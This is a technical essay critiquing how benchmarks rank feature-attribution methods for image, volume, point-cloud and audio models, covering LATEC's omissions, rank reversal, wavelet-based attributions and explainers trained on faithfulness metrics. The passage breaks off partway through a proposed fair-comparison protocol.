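The average ranks for CT also lie close together. Each is a mean of 18 ranks, from six metrics on three datasets. If all 18 rankings were random and independent, the averages of the 11 methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.75. For ResNet-50 the actual figure is 0.81. On ImageNet, with only six rankings, random rankings would give about 1.3 and the actual figure is 2.1. So there is a clear order on ImageNet and hardly any on CT. The metrics may rank the methods in opposing orders on CT, so that the differences cancel out, or they may not work well on small scans enlarged to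 224 × 224 pixels. Plain gradients share first place on CT with an average rank of 4.83, but that is therefore a poor reason to choose them.

Sensitivity, one of the six metrics, also had an odd value of exactly 0 for occlusion on ResNet-50, which means that occlusion's maps did not change at all when the input did. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's deterministic sliding window, but something else must be responsible, because the window is just as deterministic on ViT-Base, where the sensitivity was 0.467.

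The results also conflict with LATEC's on Grad-CAM. In LATEC, Grad-CAM did better on convolutional networks than on transformers for images, in both faithfulness and robustness. Kowsar and colleagues rank it first on ViT-Base and only fourth on ResNet-50. The studies differ in their networks, datasets, metrics and competing methods, so we can't tell which difference caused the conflict.

### A first place is not a measure of faithfulness

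Benchmarks like these can show which methods did better with a given network, dataset, replacement value and metric. If the order stays the same when many of those choices change, as it does at the top of LATEC's image ranking, it is a reasonable basis for a shortlist of methods for similar data and networks. The results for point clouds and CT show how easily the shortlist can fail on less similar ones.

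Benchmark rankings can't show that the top method is faithful, because some method comes first even if all of them are poor. They also don't show whether the top method led by a wide margin or by 0.002. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they compare methods with one another without assessing how faithful any single method is, and that they left out synthetic baselines.

Random controls help a little, because they show whether a method beats an uninformative ranking. In M4, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking easily on the gap between the curves but only barely on AOPC. However, an edge detector, which ignores the model, can also beat a random ranking, and neither LATEC nor the medical benchmark includes a model whose correct attribution is known.

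## Leaving out methods whose adaptation is doubtful

When a method doesn't fit a data type or an architecture, benchmark designers can adapt it or leave it out. If they adapt it poorly, it may rank low, and readers may then blame the method rather than the adaptation. Leaving the method out avoids that mistake, but readers may assume the method failed or may not notice that it is missing.

Bad adaptations are hard to spot because a broken program can still produce a complete set of scores. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) audits benchmarks for tools that trace software faults to their causes. After a library it relied on changed, one tool, CausalRCA, returned its input columns in their original order in every case tested. Another tool, CIRCA, had an accuracy of 0.432 on one dataset because 50 of the published tables contained a duplicated column. Removing the duplicates raised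 this to 0.672. CausalRCA beat CIRCA by 0.184 on the published files but was slightly behind on the corrected ones. Neither fault caused an error message, and the only check that revealed both was comparing a tool's ranking with the order of the input columns.

The same check casts doubt on LATEC's results for volumes. Three of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order there, although they disagree on point clouds. The three are faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation, which compares the size of the scores with the model's uncertainty. Twelve of the methods are also ranked in the order of the table's rows. Perhaps the three metrics returned equal or missing scores and the software sorted the methods by position, though the table alone can't confirm this. Without these metrics, DeepLIFT moves from fifth place on volumes to first,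 and gradient times input drops from first to third.

### What LATEC ran, changed and left out

Klein and colleagues made four decisions about methods that did not fit:

| Methods and setting | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on point clouds | Left out | Adapting them beyond PointNet is "not trivial" |
| Attention maps on convolutional networks | Left out | These networks have no attention heads |
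| LRP on transformers | Kept, with a different rule | The rules used for the other networks do not work there |
| All methods on language | Left out | Language has its own methods and metrics |

LATEC has 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network. Running all 17 methods with all 20 metrics on all 27 pairs of dataset and network would have given 9,180. Of the 1,620 missing combinations, 1,080 are due to leaving out attention maps and 540 to leaving out CAM methods.

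Attention maps have to be left out of tests on convolutional networks, but this affects the overall ranking. The average score for an attention map comes from one transformer, while the average for Integrated Gradients comes from three networks. Klein and colleagues normalised scores separately for each metric and dataset, which may not remove the kind of difference between models that Edin and colleagues found in AOPC.

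LRP is the clearest case of a method that was kept despite a doubtful adaptation. Its defining property is that the shares it passes back keep the same total from layer to layer, but on transformers they no longer do. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their changes bias LRP's scores and affect its performance. On transformers, LRP tied for last place in faithfulness for both images and point clouds, whereas on convolutional networks it ranked fifth of 11 for point clouds. We can't tell from these ranks how much of the drop comes from LRP itself and how much from the changed rule, but the tables present them like any other ranks. Klein and colleagues recommend replacing LRP on transformers with LRP Attention, which uses LRP to filter attention maps, but on point clouds it tied with LRP for last place in faithfulness.

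The CAM methods also needed a questionable change on transformers. Their maps would often have been empty, so Klein and colleagues used the absolute values of the activations, which makes negative activations positive. They still ranked the results, although they left the CAM methods out for point clouds because the change needed there was doubtful.

LATEC could have applied the same caution to the metrics, which remove points by moving them to the centre of the object. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining point-cloud models, reports that a PointNet classified a cloud with all 1,024 points at the origin as a guitar, with 99.2% certainty. Moving points to the centre can therefore add evidence for a particular class. This affects most of LATEC's removal tests on point clouds and every method they rank.

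Because LATEC leaves out language, its rankings apply only to computer vision, which is how Klein and colleagues present them. The omission doesn't change any of the ranks.

### Could the CAM methods have run on point clouds?

LATEC's settings specify a layer for the CAM methods in all three of its point-cloud networks, so the team had at least chosen where to read the activations. The difficult step is usually enlarging the resulting map, because a point cloud has no grid.

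*Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn, 2022) dealt with this step two years before LATEC. It calculates the map with the same formula as Grad-CAM. PointNet and DGCNN keep one set of features for each point, so each value in the map belongs to one input point and the map doesn't need to be enlarged. PointNet++ groups points and keeps features for only some of them. For such networks, the method scores the points that remain, removes them from the object, and runs the network again to score others, repeating this until every point has a score.

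Tayyub and colleagues tested the maps by removing the highest-scored points first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.53 on PointNet and 0.82 on DGCNN, against 0.90 and 0.93 for plain gradients. On PointNet++ the lead was much smaller, at 0.68 against 0.70, and plain gradients did better when the lowest-scored points were removed first. These results don't measure plain Grad-CAM, because the method also refines every map by repeatedly dropping the lowest-scored points and recalculating. Another problem on PointNet++ is that later scores explain the network's prediction for an object already missing many points.

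LATEC's third network, a transformer, also keeps only some of the points in its last layers, but Klein and colleagues could have filled in the rest of a CAM map as they did for attention maps. So it seems all three CAM methods could have run on all three networks.

The resulting scores may not mean the same thing as they do on images. Many image networks average each activation map over all positions before classifying, so every position contributes to the output in proportion to its activation. PointNet instead keeps only each feature's largest value across all points. Suppose a feature has a value of 1.0 at one point and 0.9 at another. Only the 1.0 reaches the classifier, so removing the second point alone would not change this feature's contribution to the output. But Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the same weight, which gives the second point 90% as much credit as the first.

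Plain gradients have the opposite problem. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, prove that if a PointNet has more points than features, the number of points with zero gradient is at least the difference. With 2,048 points and 1,024 features, for example, at least half the points would tie for last place. Levi and Gilboa instead score each point by summing the absolute values of its features just before the network selects the largest ones. On PointNet this gave an area of 39.2 under the accuracy curve, against 62.0 for gradients and 68.7 for random removal (lower is better). They describe their scores as a point's potential to contribute, not its actual contribution. A Grad-CAM map from the same layer would combine the same features with weights for the class, so it might also do well on a removal test, but they did not include Grad-CAM in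 their comparison.

This approach does not work for every architecture. In *InfoCons*, Li and colleagues found that strong activations marked the important points in PointNet but not in PointNet++, where a point's features mix with those of its neighbours. DGCNN also mixes neighbouring points, so each final feature, though it belongs to one point, may contain information from others. This gives some support to Klein and colleagues' distinction between PointNet and more complex networks.

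Other researchers have used CAM methods on point clouds with fewer reservations. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024) lists *BubblEX*, a framework tested on DGCNN, as using Grad-CAM. *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization* (2024) introduces a CAM method for networks that label each point in a laser scan. Removing the points that the method scored highest reduced performance on the chosen class far more than removing those it scored lowest. *SASep* (2025), which came after LATEC, used Grad-CAM to split objects into more and less important parts when training a classifier. These examples show that CAM methods can run on point clouds, but they don't show that the resulting maps are faithful.

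*FFAM* (2024) compares its own method with an adapted Grad-CAM on networks that detect objects in 3D scenes, and Grad-CAM does poorly. The paper suggests that this may be because Grad-CAM explains a class. If a scene contains five cars, a map for the class "car" can highlight all of them when the test is about only one. The low score would then mostly reflect a mismatch between what Grad-CAM explains and what the test measures.

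Klein and colleagues took Grad-CAM's activations from the last layers of the convolutional networks for images, but from earlier layers for volumes. This choice may partly explain why Grad-CAM fell from third place on images to last on volumes.

### How an omitted method changes the order of the others

Leaving out a method can also reverse the order of two of the remaining methods. Suppose three metrics rank four methods. The first two give the order A, B, C, D and the third gives B, C, D, A.

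| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank of four | Mean rank without C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | – |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | – |

B leads when all four methods are ranked, but leaving out C and D puts A in the lead, even though the scores of A and B don't change. A beats B on two of the three metrics. On the third, C and D rank between B and A, so A is three places below B when they are included and only one place below when they are left out.

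Researchers who study decisions with several criteria call this rank reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes it as a change in the final order after someone adds or removes an irrelevant alternative, and notes that it affects several major decision methods.

It also happens with real benchmark results. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one of the other classifiers in the pool moved DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime and made the difference between them statistically significant, although their own results had not changed. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, had already shown that a common significance test has this weakness. Mean ranks are still used to compare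 attribution methods, for example in *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents.

Including one more method could have changed which method came first in LATEC's point-cloud ranking. LIME is first with a mean rank of 5.18 over 11 metrics, and guided backpropagation is second with 5.27, a difference of one place on one metric. Guided backpropagation is ahead of LIME on pixel flipping and deletion. If LATEC had included Grad-CAM, and it had ranked between the two methods on those metrics and below both on the other nine, LIME would have dropped one place on each of the two metrics and guided backpropagation would have come first.

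But omissions don't always matter. If we remove the three attention maps from the point-cloud ranking and recalculate the mean ranks, the other 11 methods keep their order, except that plain gradients, previously just ahead of Expected Gradients, now tie with it. Rank reversal is mainly a danger for methods that were already close.

### Comparing ranks from lists of different lengths

LATEC ranks 17 methods on images and volumes but only 14 on point clouds. The average rank is 9 in a list of 17 and 7.5 in a list of 14, so eighth place is slightly better than average in the first and slightly worse in the second. A normalised rank puts both on the same scale:

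normalised rank = (r − 1)/(n − 1)

Here r is the method's rank and n is the number of methods. First place gives 0 and last place gives 1. Eighth place out of 17 gives 7/16 = 0.44, and eighth out of 14 gives 7/13 = 0.54.

Comparing raw ranks from lists of different lengths can reverse a result. For volumes, LRP ranked 12th of 14 methods on convolutional networks and 13th of 17 on the transformer. Its raw rank was slightly worse on the transformer, but its normalised rank was better (0.75 against 0.85, where lower is better).

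Normalising ranks corrects for how many methods are missing but not for which ones. Expected Gradients has a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14 on point clouds. If the three missing CAM methods had all done worse than Expected Gradients on every metric, its mean rank would still be 8.0, but out of 17. If they had all done better, its mean rank would be 11.0. So its normalised rank among all 17 methods could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.63.

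Averaging a method's ranks over data types creates another problem. The next table gives normalised faithfulness ranks for the networks that LATEC classes as convolutional, and each method's average over the data types it ran on. Klein and colleagues don't calculate this average, but a reader looking for one overall result easily might.

| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
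| Score-CAM | 0.31 | 0.54 | – | 0.42 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 1.00 | – | 0.58 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Score-CAM has a better average than Expected Gradients, although Expected Gradients did better on both data types where the two were compared. The average for Expected Gradients also includes point clouds, where it came last and Score-CAM was not tested.

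Grad-CAM's average of 0.58 is just as uncertain. It would be 0.38 if Grad-CAM had come first on point clouds, and 0.72 if Grad-CAM had come last.

### What to do about a missing result

The simplest remedy is to compare methods only where all of them ran. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues did this by keeping 108 of the 128 datasets in a public archive. They list their reasons for dropping the other 20, such as varying lengths or missing published results. In LATEC, keeping only the methods that ran on every network would leave 11 of 17. Every ranking would then have the same number of methods and cover the same settings, but the benchmark would no longer include Grad-CAM or attention maps, which many users want to know about. The order of the remaining methods would still depend on which ones were left.

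Another option is to leave the cells empty and compare methods in pairs, using only the settings in which both ran. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a table of such comparisons, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend significance tests that use only the two methods being compared. Adding or removing a third method then can't change the result for a pair. In the example with four methods, A beats B on two metrics out of three whether C and D are included or not. There may be no overall winner, however, since A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Different pairs may also be compared on different data.

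Some benchmarks fill in a number where a method has no result. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) finds that many benchmark studies do not report how they handled missing results, and lists several options, including substituting the worst possible value or the method's average on the remaining runs. The worst value makes sense if a program crashed on a task it was supposed to handle, because a user would face the same crash, but it is unfair to a method that nobody tried to adapt. Using the average assumes that the missing tests would have been no harder than the others. That assumption can be badly wrong, as Expected Gradients' last place on point clouds shows.

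*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) discusses replacing a failed method with a simpler one, as an analyst might do in practice. This shows how well the whole procedure works but hides the performance of the method itself. It would be especially misleading for attributions, where a benchmark might report the results of plain gradients as Grad-CAM's.

Calculating the best and worst possible ranks, as above for Grad-CAM, requires no assumption about the missing result. The range is often wide, which is appropriate when a third of the evidence is missing.

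The designers can also run the adaptation, mark it clearly and check it on a case with a known answer. For Grad-CAM on point clouds, they could plant a shape in randomly labelled objects. They could also compare two reasonable versions, such as maps from different layers. If the versions rank far apart, the adaptation matters more than the method. This takes more work than leaving the method out, and passing a test with a simple planted shape doesn't guarantee faithful maps elsewhere. Other researchers may also copy the ranking without the warning.

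Finally, the designers can ask the method's inventors to adapt it or to approve an adaptation, though inventors who have moved on to other work may never reply. The inventors know which properties an adaptation must preserve, and they would probably notice if it used the wrong layer or broke one of the method's rules. But they want their method to score well and may tune it more carefully than anyone tuned its competitors. To keep the comparison fair, the designers could give them the same tuning examples as everyone else and ask them to commit to their settings before seeing any benchmark scores.

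Even a careful adaptation may remain doubtful, because implementations of the same method can behave differently. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) cites a case in which implementations of one statistical method in two programming languages failed at different rates.

### When leaving a method out is justified

The strongest reason to leave out a method is that it requires something the model lacks, as with attention maps on convolutional networks, because inventing a substitute for the missing part would create a new method.

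It is also reasonable to exclude a method when its adaptation fails a basic check, as LRP's did on transformers when it didn't keep total relevance constant. Klein and colleagues knew this, so they should have left that version out of the main ranking or flagged the failure there. They did explain the problem in the text, which is more than many benchmark papers do.

Difficulty alone is a weaker reason to leave a method out, particularly when a published adaptation exists. For the CAM methods on point clouds, the best option would probably have been to report results for PointNet and DGCNN in a separate table, note how each network combines its points, and leave the methods out of the main ranking until their maps had passed a known-answer check. Still, omitting them, as Klein and colleagues did, was safer than ranking an untested adaptation, and their dashes show where results are missing.

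Whatever the reason, the designers should set the standard before they see the scores and apply it equally to every method. Otherwise they could drop a favourite method where it does badly and call its adaptation doubtful. They should also limit their conclusions to the settings they tested. LATEC can support a claim that Expected Gradients beats Grad-CAM on images and volumes, but it provides no evidence comparing them on point clouds.

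## Other choices that favour one method, and safeguards

A benchmark can favour one method even when every method runs on every input, because its designers still choose what the tests remove, which metrics count, how many settings to try and how to average the results. The figures published with one recent method for images, sounds and volumes show how much these choices matter.

### The Wavelet Attribution Method

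*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which assigns attributions to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as a coarse summary plus details at finer and finer scales. For example, the simplest transform turns a row of four pixels with values 8, 8, 6 and 6 into four coefficients. One records the average of 7, and a second records that the left half is 1 above the average and the right half 1 below. The other two record the differences within each half, which are both 0. Adding the pieces together gives back the original row.

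WAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient. Its two versions are WAM-SG, based on SmoothGrad, and WAM-IG, based on Integrated Gradients. Unlike per-pixel scores, WAM's scores can show that a model relies on the fine texture of an elephant's ear and not just its outline. WAM works on sounds, images and volumes but not on text or point clouds.

Its developers measure faithfulness mainly by insertion minus deletion. On scans of adrenal glands, their main table gives WAM-IG 0.098 with a 3D transformer, against 0.009 for the best rival, plain gradients. Their appendix adds two more networks and a second dataset:

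| Scans and network | WAM-IG | SmoothGrad | Best of five other rivals | WAM-IG minus SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal glands, 3D ResNet | −0.224 | 0.115 | −0.132 | −0.339 |
| Adrenal glands, 3D EfficientNet | 0.086 | −0.070 | 0.003 | 0.156 |
| Adrenal glands, 3D transformer | 0.106 | −0.051 | −0.004 | 0.157 |
| Blood vessels, 3D ResNet | −0.064 | 0.137 | 0.011 | −0.201 |
| Blood vessels, 3D EfficientNet | −0.630 | −0.674 | −0.717 | 0.044 |
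| Blood vessels, 3D transformer | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.002 | −0.035 |

WAM leads in three settings and SmoothGrad in the other three. On adrenal scans with the 3D ResNet, the four versions of WAM scored between −0.22 and −0.28 and ranked seventh to tenth out of ten. The appendix figures for the transformer differ slightly from those in the main table.

Kasmi and colleagues write that they picked the network for each data type arbitrarily. Their network for volumes happens to give WAM its largest lead of the six settings. They also say that WAM "consistently outperforms traditional attribution methods", especially on images and volumes, but for volumes their appendix supports only the weaker claim that WAM is competitive with SmoothGrad.

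The negative scores are also odd. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, a random ranking scores about zero on average, because both tests then run the model on the same kinds of partly empty input. Yet on blood vessels with the EfficientNet, all ten methods had an insertion score of 0.12 or 0.13 and a deletion score above 0.75. All ten are unlikely to be far worse than random. The comparison used LATEC's software, which starts insertion from noise but deletes voxels by turning them black, and this may explain the negative scores. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have shown what an uninformative map scores here.

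### Removing wavelets and removing pixels are different tests

On photographs, WAM scores far higher than the other methods on insertion minus deletion, but the order almost reverses on μ-fidelity, or faithfulness correlation. The table gives averages over four image networks, and higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| WAM-SG | 0.386 | 0.213 |
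| WAM-IG | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.083 | 0.178 |
| Gradient | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Much of WAM's lead in the first column could come from testing the methods on different units. In the appendix, insertion and deletion for WAM mean restoring or removing wavelet coefficients. The rival methods score pixels, so their tests presumably removed pixels, although the paper doesn't specify this. The replication code could settle the question, but the repository page by Kasmi (2025), *One Wave To Explain Them All*, lists it as something that "will be added soon".

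To see why the unit matters, suppose a model outputs 1 if the average brightness of the four-pixel row is above 5, and 0 otherwise. Removed units become 0. Restoring the pixels in the best order gives averages of 0, 2, 4, 5.5 and 7, so the output changes to 1 only at the third pixel, and the insertion score is 0.375. With wavelets, the first coefficient alone restores the average of 7, and the insertion score is 0.875. The deletion score is 0.125 in both cases. With a perfect ranking, insertion minus deletion is therefore 0.25 for pixels and 0.75 for wavelet coefficients.

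Photographs probably behave similarly. A few coarse coefficients restore a blurred copy of the whole scene, while the same number of pixels gives specks on a black background. A random control doesn't correct for this difference, because a random ranking averages zero in both units. Normalising the scores within each unit, as Edin and colleagues did for AOPC, would correct it, and the perfect ranking in each unit would then score 1.

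The audio results show how large the effect can be. The rival methods explain a mel-spectrogram, which spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them. On recordings of everyday sounds, WAM-SG scored 0.197 with wavelet coefficients but only 0.009 with the mel-spectrogram, below all four rivals. The first version of *One Wave to Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) presented this drop as evidence of the value of wavelets. It may be, but switching to the mel-spectrogram changed the unit of the test as well as the unit of the explanation. On a second dataset, of city sounds, WAM-SG scored lower with wavelets (−0.076) than with the mel-spectrogram (0.003).

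WAM-IG is Integrated Gradients in a different unit, so the scores of 0.373 and 0.001 come from the same procedure applied to two descriptions of the same photograph. The score of 0.001 is surprising because a random ranking would get the same. In M4, Integrated Gradients did far better than random scores on a similar measure, the gap between the two removal orders. The networks and settings differ, but a result this far from earlier work suggests that something in the test disadvantaged the pixel methods.

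The paper does include one comparison in a shared unit, the pointing game. WAM-IG hit the right object in 59 to 63% of cases on four networks, compared with 44 to 53% for Grad-CAM. WAM-IG clearly did better, but this result is more evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Some printed figures also need correcting. One competing method has a μ-fidelity of 1.151, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. On images and volumes, three different wavelets gave insertion and deletion scores identical to eight decimal places. Partial reconstructions from different wavelets should differ at least slightly, so the wavelet setting may not have been applied in the test. Checking that scores lie within their possible range and that changing a setting changes the result would catch both problems.

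### Metrics that resemble a method

A metric can also favour a method because the two do nearly the same thing. Occlusion and region perturbation, the form of AOPC that Samek and colleagues used, both hide patches and record the drop in output. If both use the same patches and fill, no method can beat occlusion at the first step, because occlusion ranks first the patch that causes the largest drop. Its advantage is less certain at later steps, because occlusion doesn't measure what happens when several patches are hidden together.

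The same kind of resemblance probably explains feature ablation's huge lead on one of Pereira and colleagues' tests on tables. Feature ablation correctly answers the question of what happens when a column takes its average value, so the high score is valid for that question. But the score shows little more than that the software works, and it isn't evidence about how well the method answers other questions.

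A tester can check how much of occlusion's lead comes from its resemblance to the test by using patches of another size or shape, a different fill, or groups of patches that are far apart. If occlusion stays ahead, its ranking probably captures something more general about the model.

Metrics of how concise a map is have the same problem. Klein and colleagues found that all three of their complexity metrics rated CAM and attention maps as more complex than other maps, although CAM and attention maps looked more compact and less noisy. The metrics ignore which pixels are neighbours, so they favour methods that put their scores on a few isolated pixels. Shuffling a map's pixels would turn one neat region into scattered dots without changing the map's complexity score.

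Replacement values can create a resemblance as well, which is why Picard and colleagues concluded that any choice of them favours some methods.

### Explainers trained on the metric

Some recent methods train a network to score well on faithfulness metrics. The explainer in *DeepFaith* first learns to imitate existing explanations, excluding any that score in roughly the lowest 13 to 22% on any of ten faithfulness metrics. Training later shifts towards achieving a high faithfulness correlation.

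The finished explainer is then ranked on the same ten metrics, and it comes first or ties for first on all 12 tasks, with ties on both news-article tasks. None of the ten metrics is independent of the training, and two have almost the same formula as the second training goal because the version of infidelity used is also a correlation.

*DeepFaith* defends this with a theorem that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics at once. The theorem assumes that some set of scores fits the model's response to every possible removal. This assumption fails for the four-feature model from the second section. Removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 0.5 and removing x1 and x3 together lowers it by 0.3, so x2 would need a higher score than x3. But removing x3 alone lowers the output by 0.3 and removing x2 alone does not lower it, so x3 would need a higher score than x2.

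An experiment in the same paper shows the risk of training on one metric. For a transformer that classifies retina scans, one explainer was trained only on the correlation goal and another only on existing explanations. The first did better on faithfulness correlation (0.101 against 0.032) but far worse on deletion (0.830 against 0.463, where lower is better). *DeepFaith* attributes this to training that failed to converge. Whatever the cause, anyone who compared the two only on faithfulness correlation would have picked the wrong explainer.

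Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, optimise deletion and insertion directly. Both metrics sort regions by score, and a tiny change to a score either leaves the order as it was or swaps two regions outright, so there is no useful gradient for training. Their explainer, AHA, instead lets a region be split between positions. A region might be 70% in first place and 30% in second, and the test then hides part of it at each step. Training can then adjust each score to lower deletion and raise insertion.

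They warn that optimising single pixels could let the explainer exploit weaknesses of the classifier. To limit this, they remove grid squares of varying size during training and penalise isolated peaks. They can also refine the explainer by training it for a few more steps, with the same goal, on each new photograph before explaining it. The table compares AHA with two earlier methods for vision transformers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

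| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Average drop, % (lower) | Confidence rises, % of images (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 | 43.5 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 |

AHA did not train on the last two measures. Both multiply the photograph by the attribution map, which darkens low-scored areas, and record how the model's confidence changes. The refined version scores best on the two measures AHA trained on, but TIS scores best on the other two. On a second transformer, the refined version also had the best average drop, so some of the improvement carries over to a measure AHA did not train on.

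These two measures also have a weakness, because a map that gave every pixel the highest score would leave the photograph unchanged and have an average drop of zero, the best possible result. A metric can therefore be independent of the training and still measure faithfulness poorly. Schinagl and colleagues report that ROAD and a test against object outlines also favour AHA. But ROAD is another removal test, and the outline test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. AHA also processes each photograph with DINOv3, a large vision network separate from the classifier, which may be one reason its maps follow outlines so closely.

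### Is it wrong to optimise the score?

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) give the best defence of this approach in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, arguing that if the areas under the insertion and deletion curves define a desirable property, optimising them directly is more principled than using a heuristic and hoping it scores well. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to rank features so that the top k keep the model's output close to the original, with k drawn at random each time.

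They also prove when the best ranking gives the best feature set at every size. The best set of n features must always lie inside the best set of n + 1, and interactions can break this condition. Suppose x1 and x2 add 0.5 only when both are present, and x3 adds 0.3 on its own. The best single feature is x3, but the best pair is x1 and x2, so no ranking can be best at both sizes. The ranking with the largest insertion area starts with x3 and so misses the best pair.

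The defence is sound for a user who has a definite question and a test that matches it. For example, an engineer who wants the smallest part of an image that preserves a prediction should search for that part. A good result then shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanation is faithful in any wider sense, because the search optimised the same metric.

Testing on new images is not enough to restore that independence. It shows whether the explainer's high scores generalise, but if the metric gives high scores to patterns that exploit the model's reaction to grey patches, the explainer will produce such patterns on new images too. The evaluation also needs a held-out metric, one not used for training, filtering or choosing settings. This metric should change the input in a different way, because a second removal test with the same fill is likely to repeat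 the first one's errors. A test with a planted feature, where the correct answer is known, would be better still.

Møller and colleagues report good results on two further metrics and a pass on the weight randomisation check. One metric measures stability, and the other is based on finding a minimal set of features to delete, which is close to the training goal. Their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-scored features first, which repeats the insertion test in reverse. The usual deletion test removes the highest-scored features first and can give a different result from insertion.

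### Unequal tuning and selective metrics

Developers often give a new method more attention than its rivals. In the tests on volumes, WAM had four of the ten entries because its developers ran each of its two versions with one and two levels of detail, while each rival had one entry. If all ten entries were equally good and their scores varied independently, a WAM entry would come first 40% of the time, or in 2.4 of the six settings on average. One came first in three. The number of levels also affected the scores. On the adrenal scans with the transformer, WAM-IG scored 0.106 with two levels and 0.026 with one.

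Poor settings for competing methods can also skew a comparison. *DeepFaith* gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten altered inputs each, although the images had 196 patches to score. More samples would have taken more time, and speed is a fair reason to prefer a trained explainer. But the comparison can't show how faithful LIME is with enough samples.

Klein and colleagues chose the settings of the attribution methods in LATEC by looking at example maps. They sensibly wanted to avoid tuning on the metrics they would later report, but choosing by eye can favour maps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful. It is safer to tune on separate inputs, try the same number of settings for each method, and report that number.

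The choice of headline metric can matter as much as tuning. On the recordings of everyday sounds, Integrated Gradients led on deletion, on insertion minus deletion, and on the drop in class score after silencing the highlighted part. WAM-SG led on insertion and on how often the model gave the same answer from the highlighted part alone (72% of recordings, against 52% for the best rival). So WAM-SG was better at finding a part that is enough for the prediction, while Integrated Gradients was better at finding a part the prediction depends on. Reporting only one of these results as "faithfulness" hides that difference.

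### Compare methods in pairs

Averages can hide how methods compare on the same input. Over the six settings with volumes, WAM-IG averages −0.119 and SmoothGrad −0.083. Both averages depend heavily on one setting, blood vessels with the EfficientNet, where every method scored below −0.6. Treating the two methods' scores as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to 0.34 for the difference between the averages.

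Subtracting the scores within each setting removes the part that all methods share. The six differences in the last column of the first table average −0.036, with a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.17. This interval is much narrower but still includes zero, so the six settings don't show which method is better. Even this interval is too narrow, because the settings share two datasets and three networks and so are not independent.

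The tester also has to decide what to pair. Comparing the methods scan by scan on one network would give hundreds of pairs and probably a narrow interval, but it would only show whether WAM-IG is better for that network. The result may differ for the next network. On adrenal scans, the difference was −0.339 with one network and 0.157 with another. The number of networks and datasets therefore matters more than the number of scans when predicting whether WAM-IG will be better for a new network.

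In LATEC, Klein and colleagues compare two methods with the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which treats their ranks as separate samples and ignores that both methods were ranked on the same metrics. If method A ranked exactly one place above method B on all 11 faithfulness metrics, with ranks spread from first to last, the two lists of ranks would overlap almost completely and this test would find no significant difference. A paired sign test would give a p-value of 0.001, although that figure would be too small if the metrics are related.

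Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about two "significant" differences on average. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04 would all count as significant without the correction. With it, the first passes because it is below 0.017 (0.05/3), but the second fails because it is above 0.025 (0.05/2), so the third fails too.

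A paired interval is usually more useful than a p-value, since it shows whether the difference is large enough to matter. Overall scores such as Meta-Rank can't show this, because they count wins and ignore their size.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Each step below prevents a particular error. The first five come before anyone sees the results.

1. **State the purpose.** Write down the question the attribution should answer, such as "which part of this scan would change the diagnosis if it were missing?", and choose the main metric to match. This prevents a team from picking whichever metric its method wins. Give the metric's formula too, because two papers may use "deletion" for different tests.

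2. **Fix the unit.** Remove the same pieces of input for every method. If a method needs its own unit, run its closest relative in that unit as well, or place each score between the worst and best possible for the unit. Otherwise a method can win because its pieces are larger or more informative.

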